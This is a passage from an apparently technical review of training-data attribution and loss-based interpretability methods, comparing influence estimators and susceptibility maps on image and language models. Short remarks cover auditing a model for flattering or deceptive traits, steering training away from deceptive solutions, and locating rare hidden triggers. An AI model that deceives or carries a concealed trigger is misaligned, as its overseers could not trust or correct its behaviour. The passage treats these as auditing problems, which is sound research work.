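Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF, EK-FAC, gradient similarity and TRAK on ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier with about two million weights. TRAK compresses gradients with random projections and then applies a rough correction for curvature. The researchers trained 100 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and measured each model's loss on all 10,000 test images. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

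The BIF matched EK-FAC, and both beat TRAK and gradient similarity. The BIF did slightly better when the pool of training images was small, and EK-FAC did slightly better when it was large, though the difference on large pools was within the margin of error. The BIF's advantage on small pools may come from its sensitivity to the finer shape of the loss, but the researchers say they cannot rule out other explanations, such as errors in EK-FAC's approximation. TRAK might have scored better if the researchers had averaged over several trained models instead of using only one.

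The scores varied a lot between the five repeats, but within each repeat the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity gave similar results. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general do not capture the true effect of individual examples. The test also required a long extrapolation, because they calculated influence on a model trained for eight passes through its data, while each retrained model made one pass through a smaller set.

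Deng and colleagues eliminated most of the noise in retraining by removing an example from a single training step and replaying the rest of the run unchanged. With their formula for the AdamW optimiser, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects fell sharply at higher learning rates. For a small convolutional network, it was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.09 at 0.001. For the language model Llama 3.2-1B, it was 0.67 at 0.0000005 and 0.28 at 0.000006. The formula treats each step as linear, which is less accurate for larger steps. A method's score in one training setup is therefore a poor guide to its score in another.

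The BIF did worse on text. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, each on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. They then measured the copies' losses on 256 other passages.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

None of these scores is high, and the BIF scored about half as high as a method that ignores curvature. The BIF's 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Someone studying a model too large to retrain could not run that search, because choosing the best setting requires the retrained models. On images, the choice of settings mattered much less, as long as the sampler's loss had settled.

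The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling language models and expect better samplers to close it. They may be right, but another possible cause is that they varied only the attention weights when they estimated the BIF, while fine-tuning changed all the weights.

### Speed

EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF on ResNet-9. In a separate test on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models.

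Most of this reversal comes from EK-FAC's preparation stage, which the BIF doesn't have. EK-FAC has to estimate and decompose its curvature matrices before it can score anything, and the computation needed to decompose them grows with the cube of a layer's width. For the Pythia models, Kreer and colleagues estimated the matrices from a million sequences, and storing the results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 41 GiB.

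The comparison also favored the BIF because it involved only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. The BIF has to run every sequence through the model at every sample, so 2,000 samples required 836,000 forward passes. Searching a million training sequences would require two billion. After computing its matrices, EK-FAC needs one gradient per training sequence for each batch of queries, and a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes. For a large corpus and a few batches of queries, EK-FAC would need far less computation, and the researchers themselves recommend it for large searches. They recommend the BIF for small datasets or for scores between individual tokens, which it calculates all at once.

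Nobody checked the BIF's accuracy on the models where it was a hundred times faster, because retraining them would have taken too much compute. The speed test also used different settings from the fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M. The pull that keeps samples near the trained model had a strength of 300 in the speed test and 50,000 in the fine-tuning test. No retraining experiment on text has tested the BIF with the settings used in the speed test.

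Speed also depends on software. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end GPUs. It was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and the competitors included the one Kreer's team used for EK-FAC. Part of the BIF's advantage may therefore disappear as EK-FAC software improves.

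### Removing a grammatical pattern

The LDS removes examples at random, but an auditor usually wants to know something more specific, such as whether a method can find the data that taught a model one particular thing. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by deciding in advance what the model should have learned from particular sentences.

They trained one model on a full corpus and another, starting from the same random weights, only on the sentences without a chosen property. If only the first model preferred the correct sentence in a minimal pair, they counted that preference as learned from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions traced the preference to those sentences. They repeated this with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, using GPT-2-type models with about 125 or 356 million parameters.

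Four of the properties were grammatical:

- Existential "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- Wh-islands, which restrict the word order of questions, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore".
- Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself".

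The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. Precision is the share of the top ten that had the property. They compared gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. The results for the largest training set were:

| | "There" | Wh-islands | Polarity items | Reflexives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
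| Accuracy, full data | 98.1% | 58.7% | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, filtered data | 91.3% | 44.5% | 54.0% | 49.9% |
| Pairs learned from the removed data | 69 | 191 | 33 | 354 |
| Precision, gradient similarity | 76.7% | 37.1% | 34.5% | 11.9% |
| Precision, TrackStar | 77.8% | 15.4% | 45.2% | 20.1% |
| Precision, K-FAC | 85.5% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was best on all four, but some of the figures are fragile. The result for polarity items is based on only 33 pairs. When the researchers scored sentences by their average log-probability per token instead of the total, only 8 pairs qualified and K-FAC's precision fell to 27.5%. The same change raised its precision for reflexives to 46.2%. The filter for "there" probably missed some sentences, since the filtered model still got 91.3% of the pairs right. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once, so random variation between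 training runs could have affected the results.

Keyword search is a useful baseline for such tests because it doesn't use the model. The researchers used BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% on reflexives, more than three times as high as K-FAC, tied with K-FAC on wh-islands, and did worse on "there" and polarity items. The perfect score was easy to get because "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word. Subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves a search for "himself", and nearly any sentence containing "himself" has the property.

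Still, if a search that ignores the model can achieve perfect precision, high precision doesn't show that a method has found what this particular model learned from. Better evidence would be higher precision on pairs that the model had learned from the removed sentences than on pairs it had not learned. Sindlinger and colleagues checked this and nearly always found higher precision on the learned pairs. But the difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands, so much of what K-FAC found there may only have resembled the query.

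### Facts are harder

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was very common in the corpus. They tested only facts whose two parts appeared together at least ten times. The model had to rank the right answer first under three different phrasings.

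Filtering reduced accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% for a model trained on the general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for one trained on Wikipedia. Sometimes it helped. For example, removing "Warsaw" from the data meant it no longer competed with "Prague" as an answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Only 52 facts in the first model and 261 in the second were learned with the sentences but not without them.

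The best precision was 35% on the general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. BM25 did worse, but the test put it at a disadvantage. When the two statements are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction removes "Paris", so BM25 can no longer distinguish a sentence about Paris and France from any other sentence about France. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences using only the correct statement. They cite earlier studies that found BM25 better than influence methods at retrieving sentences that support a fact.

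Among the rest of K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia, about 66% of the sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Others had the right relation but the wrong answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a query about the capital of France. Around 22% had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to their normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

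The grammatical tests had similar near misses. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model learn "The boy hurt himself" because both link a pronoun to the subject, and a sentence with negation but no polarity item could help with "anymore". These examples are errors only if the model did not learn from them, and precision does not measure whether it did.

### Removing the near misses

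Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested such sentences directly. They trained five small transformers (67 million parameters each) on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to rank every sentence by its influence on the model's preference for the grammatical sentence in a pair. They set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, then retrained without the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus).

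Accuracy on new pairs fell more than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest reduced accuracy less, so shared words do not explain the result.

The damage was also specific, since removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by 0.3. The removed sentences met some of the phenomenon's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For a test of reflexives after a long subject with a relative clause, one removed sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but not the relative clause.

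This makes the low precision in the previous experiments look less bad. Sentences that directly showed the phenomenon made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, so a method that retrieved only direct examples would miss most of the influential ones.

The new pairs came from the same templates and limited vocabulary as the pairs the researchers used to choose the sentences, so the removal may partly have damaged the models' handling of those templates. The largest drops tended to come where the models had barely learned the phenomenon. One was on a type of question where they had scored 31%, well below chance, so it is unclear what grammatical knowledge they could have lost. In the five phenomena with enough direct examples to test, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the indirect ones. But Dai and colleagues picked the direct examples at random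 and the indirect ones from the top of the ranking, so this does not show that indirect evidence is more important in general.

### When deletion fails

A fine-tuning experiment gave much less encouraging results. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether four open-weight models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to estimate which fine-tuning examples most encourage or discourage this behaviour. They then deleted 2.5% of the data or doubled its weight, and retrained the models with the data in the same order.

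The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. Varying the weight did not produce a steady trend. Influence functions are meant to predict the effects of deleting and reweighting training data, so the method failed at the task it was designed for.

The same examples had large effects when the researchers kept the questions and rewrote the answers. The model declined to answer more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when they answered the question. Some effect was expected, because rewriting adds new training data for the behaviour. But rewriting random examples had a smaller effect, so EK-FAC had found questions relevant to the behaviour, even though deleting them changed little.

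It is not clear why deletion worked for Dai's team and failed here. One plausible reason is that Dai's models learned everything from the corpus the researchers edited, while Luo's had already been pretrained and may have learned the behaviour then. The two studies also used different measures. A slight change in probabilities can reverse a model's preference between two sentences but may not change what it writes. For an auditor, a list of influential documents can be on the right topic and still be a poor guide to what to delete.

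### Agreement between methods is not a substitute

The grammar experiment by Dai and colleagues required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models were thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. They cite evidence that data tend to affect small and large models in similar ways. But larger models seem to draw on texts that share fewer words with the query, so precision measured on small models may not carry over. Nearly all of the language models in these experiments were ordinary transformers. One exception was Qwen3.5-2B, which uses recurrent layers in place of most of its attention layers, but Luo and colleagues tested only EK-FAC when they retrained it. The BIF's formula does not depend on a model's architecture, but Kreer and colleagues checked the BIF by retraining only ResNet-9 and Pythia-14M, so its accuracy across architectures is largely untested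 by retraining.

When retraining takes too much compute, agreement among several attribution methods is a weak substitute, because it may only reflect a shared source of information. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five datasets. The methods variously used gradients, the model's activations, separate text-embedding models, or only shared words. Methods that relied on the same source of information were often similar, but agreement across sources was low.

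The rank correlation between gradient similarity and its Hessian-corrected version was close to zero on average, yet the scores from one could predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth take results like this to mean that methods can agree about pairs of documents while disagreeing about the full ranking.

A simpler explanation comes from the predictor, which was fitted separately for each query with one input and no constant term. Its accuracy is roughly the share of pairs that the two methods put in the same order, or in the opposite order if that share is larger. An accuracy of 0.75 could therefore mean that the methods agree on three quarters of the pairs or disagree on that many. If the average correlation is near zero, the methods probably agree on some queries and reverse each other on others. A method that needs little compute would then be a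 poor substitute for one that needs much more, unless someone already knew which queries it reversed.

The study did no retraining, so it can't show which methods are right. Agreement between two gradient methods is weak evidence that either is right, because both may make the same error.

### Asking about the right quantity

Some apparent failures of influence functions come from the choice of query. The loss on "The boy hurt himself" includes the loss on "boy" and "hurt", so a training sentence can be influential because it is about boys or injuries. Subtracting the influence on "The boy hurt herself" removes most of this effect. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the subtraction made little difference for "there", wh-islands and facts, but was essential for reflexives and polarity items.

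Many behaviours have no such matched counterpart. An auditor investigating what made a model flattering or deceptive would struggle to write two replies that differ only in that trait. Sindlinger and colleagues report that *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) showed that the usual loss-based score finds training examples related to generic concepts in the query rather than to the trait itself. Replacing the loss with a measure of the trait taken from inside the model gave more direct matches.

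The influence formula allows this because it works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. But someone first has to find the trait in the model's activations, which requires an internals-based tool that works on the model's architecture.

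## Maps drawn from loss responses

A Bayesian influence function (BIF) gives one number for each pair of inputs. With thousands of inputs, researchers can arrange these numbers in a table, look for groups, and draw a map of which inputs the model treats alike. Nobody knows what the correct map of a large network looks like, so the method is easier to judge first on a system whose structure the researchers built.

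### A wall in a simulated magnet

The simulated magnet that Elliott and Murfet used, called the Ising model, is one such system. Each spin is +1 or −1, and two neighbouring spins lower the energy by 1 if they agree and raise it by 1 if they disagree. The probability of an arrangement of spins is proportional to *e* to the power of −β times its energy, where β is the inverse temperature. Two neighbours with no other spins attached have a covariance of tanh β, which is 0.34 when β is 0.35. If no chain of neighbours links two spins, their covariance is zero, so covariances give information about which parts of the grid are connected.

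To make the wall in the 20 by 20 grid, the researchers switched off all but one spin in a middle column. The left and right edges of the grid also touched, which gave the two halves a second, longer connection. At each temperature, they used 20,000 arrangements to estimate the covariances of one spin in the left half.

| Inverse temperature β | Covariance with own half and other half |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.2 | Both small |
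| About 0.35 | Own half more than 25 times larger |
| About 0.44 (critical point) | Both large, ratio near 1 |
| Well above 0.44 | Both collapse |

The collapse at the end is an artifact of the simulation, which gets stuck with nearly all the spins aligned one way. A sampler that stays near one trained neural network is also confined to a single region.

In a second experiment, the grid had three regions. Region A filled the left half and was open to both B (top right) and C (bottom right), while a wall separated B from C. Elliott and Murfet placed two test spins in each region and measured their covariance with each region's total at β = 0.44.

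| Test spin | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper part of A | 25 to 41 | 15 | 3 |
| Lower part of A | 25 to 41 | 4 | 13 |
| In B | 11 to 16 | 25 to 41 | 0 to 1 |
| In C | 11 to 16 | 0 to 1 | 25 to 41 |

The numbers are enough to tell which region each spin is in, and even whether a spin in A is nearer to B or to C. But the researchers already knew the regions when they added up the spins in each one. Without that knowledge, they would have needed the covariances between all the spins and a way to sort the spins into groups. Researchers studying a neural network usually face this harder problem.

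### From spins to inputs

The loss kernel applies the same idea to a network, with weight settings in place of arrangements and losses in place of spins. For inputs z and z′ it is

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

where SGLD draws the weights w from low-loss settings near the trained model. This is the BIF with its sign reversed, except that neither input has to come from the training data. To draw a map, Adam and colleagues divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses to get a correlation R, and treat 1 − R as a distance. A program called UMAP then places the inputs in two or three dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together.

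They prove that the kernel is zero for two tasks that use separate weights. Suppose the losses on one task depend only on weights a, and the losses on the other only on weights b. The total loss is then L₁(a) + L₂(b), and the main factor in the sampling density splits in two:

exp(−β[L₁(a) + L₂(b)]) = exp(−βL₁(a)) × exp(−βL₂(b))

The pull towards the trained weights also splits into separate terms for a and b, because a squared distance is a sum over individual weights. So a and b vary independently, and losses on different tasks have zero covariance.

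To test this, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add and divide modulo 97. In this arithmetic, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97, and dividing by a number undoes multiplying by it. The model reached perfect accuracy on its training data. They then computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were often much larger. The map had one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small third one for division problems that start with zero, whose answer is always zero.

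In a separate analysis, they measured the average change in loss on each input when the weights varied, then found the first principal component of these changes, the direction along which the inputs differ most. Position along it separated the tasks with a ROC-AUC of 0.931, so a random addition problem and a random division problem would fall in the right order 93.1% of the time. This figure does not measure how well the kernel itself separates the tasks, because it comes from average changes in loss rather than covariances between inputs.

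Adam and colleagues say they do not understand the network well enough to confirm that it used separate mechanisms. The proof does not work in reverse, because losses that depend on the same weight can also have zero covariance. Suppose changing one weight by w changes the loss on one input by w and the loss on another by w². If w and −w are equally likely, the two changes have zero covariance, even though both come from the same weight.

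The experiment also made the tasks easier to separate by giving each its own vocabulary. Each task therefore had its own input weights for those tokens, regardless of what happened in later layers. A harder test would use the same number tokens for both tasks and a single symbol to indicate the operation.

### Dogs, colours and wrong labels

The next network was Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy in which a fox terrier is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. The network learned only the labels, not the hierarchy.

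Adam and colleagues computed the kernel for 10,000 images that the network had not trained on, which took three hours on four A100 GPUs. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds, insects and crustaceans each had their own region. At the start of training the map had almost no structure. Animals and objects began to separate by step 710, and dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388.

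To check the agreement with WordNet, the researchers took the 30 nearest neighbours of each image, leaving out those with the same label. They then calculated the lift, which is the share of neighbour pairs in the same WordNet category divided by the share of random pairs in the same category. If 20% of neighbour pairs and 4% of random pairs share a category, the lift is 5. The lift was above 1, and was highest at the middle levels of the hierarchy, between broad groups like "animal" and very narrow ones.

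Neighbours with the same label were left out because random changes to the final layer's weights can raise or lower the loss on every image with a given label at the same time. Ten sampling steps on an *untrained* network were enough to recover every label. Losses can therefore be correlated because of how the output layer is built, even if the network has learned nothing.

The map also depends on γ, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. With a weak pull, neighbouring images tended to share colours. As the pull got stronger, colour mattered less and WordNet categories mattered more. Both maps may correctly describe how the network responds to changes of different sizes, just as the wall in the magnet was visible only at some temperatures. But someone who chooses γ to make the map agree with WordNet cannot use that agreement as independent evidence for the map.

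Adam and colleagues report that kernels computed with different strong pulls toward the trained weights were almost the same. As the pull gets stronger, the samples stay so close to those weights that the losses become nearly linear, and the kernel approaches ordinary gradient similarity. The main map used γ = 4,000 and nβ = 20, which makes the pull stronger than the loss's own curvature in every direction where the second derivative of the average loss is below 200. The stable maps may therefore depend little on the wider shape of the loss, which sampling was meant to capture.

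Agreement with WordNet is only modest evidence, because photographs of dogs look alike and many measures of similarity would group them. An experiment with wrong labels is more informative about the network. The researchers gave 1,000 random training images the wrong label and trained the network to convergence. The mislabelled images formed their own cluster, and the variance of their losses averaged 2.138, compared with 1.112 for the others. Ranking images by this variance distinguished the mislabelled ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. This is probably because memorising an exception requires precise weights, so small changes to the weights affect its loss more than that of an image the network classifies using features shared with many others.

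### Related words in Pythia-2.8B

The token-level BIF gives similar links between individual words. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found that it linked "She" to "elle" and "3" to "three", and that the loss on "objectives" was strongly correlated with the losses on "goals", "motives" and the first part of "Maximizing". Word overlap could not have produced these links, since the words share few letters and some are in different languages.

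The examples are hard to evaluate without knowing how typical they are. Pairing each token in one 500-token passage with each token in another gives 250,000 pairs, so some of the highest correlations would probably look meaningful by chance. It would help if people judged the top hundred pairs alongside pairs chosen by gradient similarity or by a dictionary of word meanings, without knowing which method chose each pair. Even a reliable link between "She" and "elle" would show only that the same weight changes affect both predictions, not whether the model has a single representation of the two words.

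### Susceptibilities and the average token

The loss kernel compares inputs but does not say which part of the network connects them. Component-level susceptibilities add this. Let φ be the rise in the model's average loss L when only the weights of component C vary. If someone mixes a little more of token y in context x into the data, the average of φ changes at a rate proportional to

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ(x, y) − L]

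where ℓ(x, y) is the loss on that token. The derivation is the same as for the BIF, with φ as the behaviour of interest.

A negative value is what Baker and colleagues call expressing a token, and a positive value is what they call suppressing it. A small example shows that the second label is not always right. Suppose three settings of an attention head's weights raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and have these effects on three tokens:

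| Token | Change in its loss | χ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.02 |
| Second | 0, 0, 0 | +0.01 |
| Third | 0, −0.1, −0.2 | +0.02 |

Damaging the head makes the first token harder to predict and the third easier, so "expressing" and "suppressing" fit them well. The second token also has a positive susceptibility, although the head has no effect on it. The formula subtracts the average loss, so zero means an average response rather than no response. A positive susceptibility may therefore mean only that the head matters less for this token than for most.

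Comparing tokens with each other, or heads with each other, is safer than interpreting the sign of one number. Baker and colleagues made such comparisons in their two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. Earlier researchers had studied this model by deleting heads one at a time. Two heads in the second layer were induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After "the cat ... the", for example, an induction head raises the probability of "cat". Three heads in the first layer supported them by keeping track of the current and previous tokens. The other six heads in the second layer mostly helped predict common sequences of tokens, so the earlier researchers called them multigram heads.

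Baker and colleagues drew 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, calculated every head's susceptibility to each token, and looked for principal components in each layer.

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads respond alike, with word endings opposed to word starts |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit is opposed to the other heads |
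| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly related to closing brackets |

The second component had positive weights on all the heads in the induction circuit and negative weights on the rest. In the data, it contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. The calculation used no information about which heads belonged to the circuit.

It accounted for only 0.39% of the variance in the second layer, but noise would be unlikely to split the heads correctly. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and only one puts the two induction heads in one group and the six multigram heads in the other. The same split appeared in all four training runs examined. This is the best evidence so far that a map made from losses can recover a known division inside a language model.

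The method is expensive because it needs separate weight samples for each head. One analysis of all 384 heads in a single version of the model cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

### Watching the map during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues followed the same small transformer through training. They gave each token in its context a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and used UMAP to plot the tokens at four points between steps 900 and 49,900. They coloured the tokens by type, such as word starts, word endings, numbers, spaces and repeated sequences.

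The drawing is long and thin, with coloured stripes by the end of training, and the researchers call it the "rainbow serpent". Its length comes from the first principal component, which explained 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end. Susceptibilities across the heads are high for tokens at one end of the drawing and low for tokens at the other.

Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent grew thicker and the repeated sequences moved to one side. Most of the induction circuit's growth happened in the same period, according to earlier measurements on this model. Over those steps, the second component's share of the variance among repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This share was calculated from the susceptibilities, so it avoids the distortions of distance and density that UMAP can introduce in the drawing.

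The researchers also found a structure in the map that they had not been looking for. By step 9,000, a group of spaces that followed other spaces had separated from the main body. By the end of training they formed a fin, with spaces that came after longer runs of spaces generally further out. Some tokens at its edge followed hundreds of spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had developed a way to count spaces, perhaps spread over many heads, but they cannot explain how it works.

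A model might also produce the same order without counting, if it became more confident of another space as the run got longer. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing whether the model does anything that depends on the exact number of spaces, such as matching the indentation of an earlier line of code, and then looking for the weights or activations responsible.

The overall shape was very similar in three other training runs with different starting weights, even though different heads performed the same functions in each run. This consistency is an advantage over a list of important heads, which would change from run to run. However, all four models had the same design and tokenizer. Because the tokenizer produced many separate space tokens, the fin might be smaller or missing with a different one.

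### Changing the data to change the structure

Maps like these show correlations, so an intervention is a better test of whether what they show is real. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to choose training data that should produce a particular internal structure.

Let dh be a list of small changes to the amounts of different data, and dμ the resulting changes in the measured structures. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, then, apart from a constant factor,

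dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ⁺ dμ

where the pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change to the data that comes closest to the target. For example, suppose one unit of data A raises structure 1 by 2 and structure 2 by 1, and one unit of data B does the reverse. To raise structure 1 by 3 and leave structure 2 alone, the equation gives two more units of A and one fewer of B. Adding only A would have changed both structures.

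The first experiment used the second principal component from the 3-million-parameter transformer. Wang and Murfet selected the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit and multiplied their loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 during training. They trained four models with each weighting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and scored higher on a standard test for induction. Models with the ordinary weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

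This confirms that the selected tokens matter for the circuit, but the result is not very surprising. Most of those tokens were in repeated sequences, and a model is unlikely to learn to predict repetition if training doesn't reward it. A programmer could select repeated sequences with a simple rule, without using susceptibilities. The experiment would be more convincing if the tokens chosen by susceptibility had a larger effect than the same number of tokens chosen by such a rule.

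In the second experiment, the right data were much harder to guess. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, as "(()())" is. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but the wrong order, such as "())(". Two rules therefore worked perfectly in training. Nested checks the order of the brackets, and Equal-Count only compares the numbers. The excluded strings show which rule a model has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

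Since Bayesian inference favours the lower LLC when two solutions have equal loss, Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities in 30 models and found two types:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". These should make Nested more complex and so favour Equal-Count.
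- "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind and mostly have more closing than opening brackets as one reads along, such as "))(())". These should make Equal-Count more complex and so favour Nested.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives no direct information about which rule is right. The researchers then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
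|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Towards Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Towards Nested | 0.497 |

Both shifts were in the predicted direction, but only the first happened for the predicted reason. In the first, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of models that used Nested and barely changed that of the others, as intended. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the LLC of models that used Equal-Count, but they lowered it in all the models. This still favoured Nested, because the LLC fell most in models that used it. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a linear approximation.

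The result therefore supports using susceptibilities to find influential data more than it supports the theory of why those data work. The mix of rules may be sensitive to any change in the dataset, so a comparison that added a similar number of strings with no predicted effect would also have been useful.

Two models can do equally well in training on the bracket task and behave differently afterwards, which is also a central worry about deception. But Wang and Murfet began with models that had learned each rule, and they knew from tests on the excluded strings which model had learned which rule. A developer who wanted to steer training away from deception would need examples of deceptive and honest solutions and a reliable way to tell them apart, which would already solve much of the problem.

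### Hundreds of clusters in larger models

The small transformer had a handful of clear patterns. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looked for more in Pythia-14M by calculating susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context. It linked tokens with similar susceptibilities and searched for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. If a tenth of a group's links lead outside, its conductance is about 0.1, while a random group in a large network has a conductance close to 1.

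The analysis produced 510 clusters. Some separated different uses of the same symbol. For example, asterisks that meant multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks that marked emphasis in formatted text. Other clusters grouped different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Clustering by token identity alone would have produced neither result.

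Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations down into many simpler patterns. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M, so a cluster without a match does not show that either method was wrong. A match does not prove that the two methods found the same computation either, because many clusters contain only one predicted token, and a feature might match just by responding to that token.

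The clusters from Pythia-14M stayed grouped when the researchers recalculated the susceptibilities in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models themselves, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably learn at least as many patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that they found fewer clusters because sampling is harder with more weights, distances are noisier with more components, and a larger model responds to more patterns at once, which blurs the groups. If so, the method loses detail as models grow. Nobody has shown that it works at the scale of the leading models.

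Clusters also have to be labeled by inspecting their members. Here Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the labels and people checked them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members. But a label like "closing quotation mark" describes the inputs, not what the network does with them, and clusters may not match the network's mechanisms one to one. To find out, researchers would have to study the internals by intervening on particular weights or activations, and they could use the map to choose which inputs to start with.

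Patterns that are rare in the sampled text are unlikely to form a cluster. A cluster for dashes between phrases had 60 members. To collect 60 examples of a trigger that affects one token in a million, Gordon and colleagues would have needed about 60 million samples, 77 times as many as they used. An auditor who already suspected a trigger could add examples of it to the map and see where they fell.

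## Comparisons across architectures

Calling a method architecture-agnostic may mean that it runs on a new design without changes, that it is as accurate there as on older designs, or that its results mean the same thing on both. A method can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, gradient similarity runs on any differentiable network, but in the model y = abx it can give different scores for different values of the weights a and b that compute the same function.

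### Running without changes

Loss-based methods do best by this standard. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured losses the same way on transformers and Mamba. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compared 1,018 models, including some mixture-of-experts models, on one set of texts.

| Procedure | Designs on which researchers have run it |
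|---|---|
| Loss on chosen texts | Transformers, mixture-of-experts models, Mamba |
| Low-rank tables of logits | Transformers, Mamba |
| Loss kernel | A transformer, a convolutional network |
| BIF | Transformers, two convolutional networks |
| Estimated LLC | Deep linear networks, a convolutional network, transformers |
| Susceptibilities of attention heads | Transformers |

The table lists no recurrent model, such as Mamba, for any procedure that needs the weights. Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as suitable for any differentiable model, whereas EK-FAC covers only certain layers, but they are describing which models the formula allows, not which ones anyone has tried.

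The loss of a mixture-of-experts model is not differentiable everywhere, because a small change to the weights can make the router choose a different sub-network, and the loss can then jump. An influence function uses only the slopes and curvature at the trained weights, so it misses the jump. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) uses losses at many nearby weight settings, so it would include the jump if the samples crossed it. Nobody seems to have tested which of the two better predicts the results of retraining such a model.

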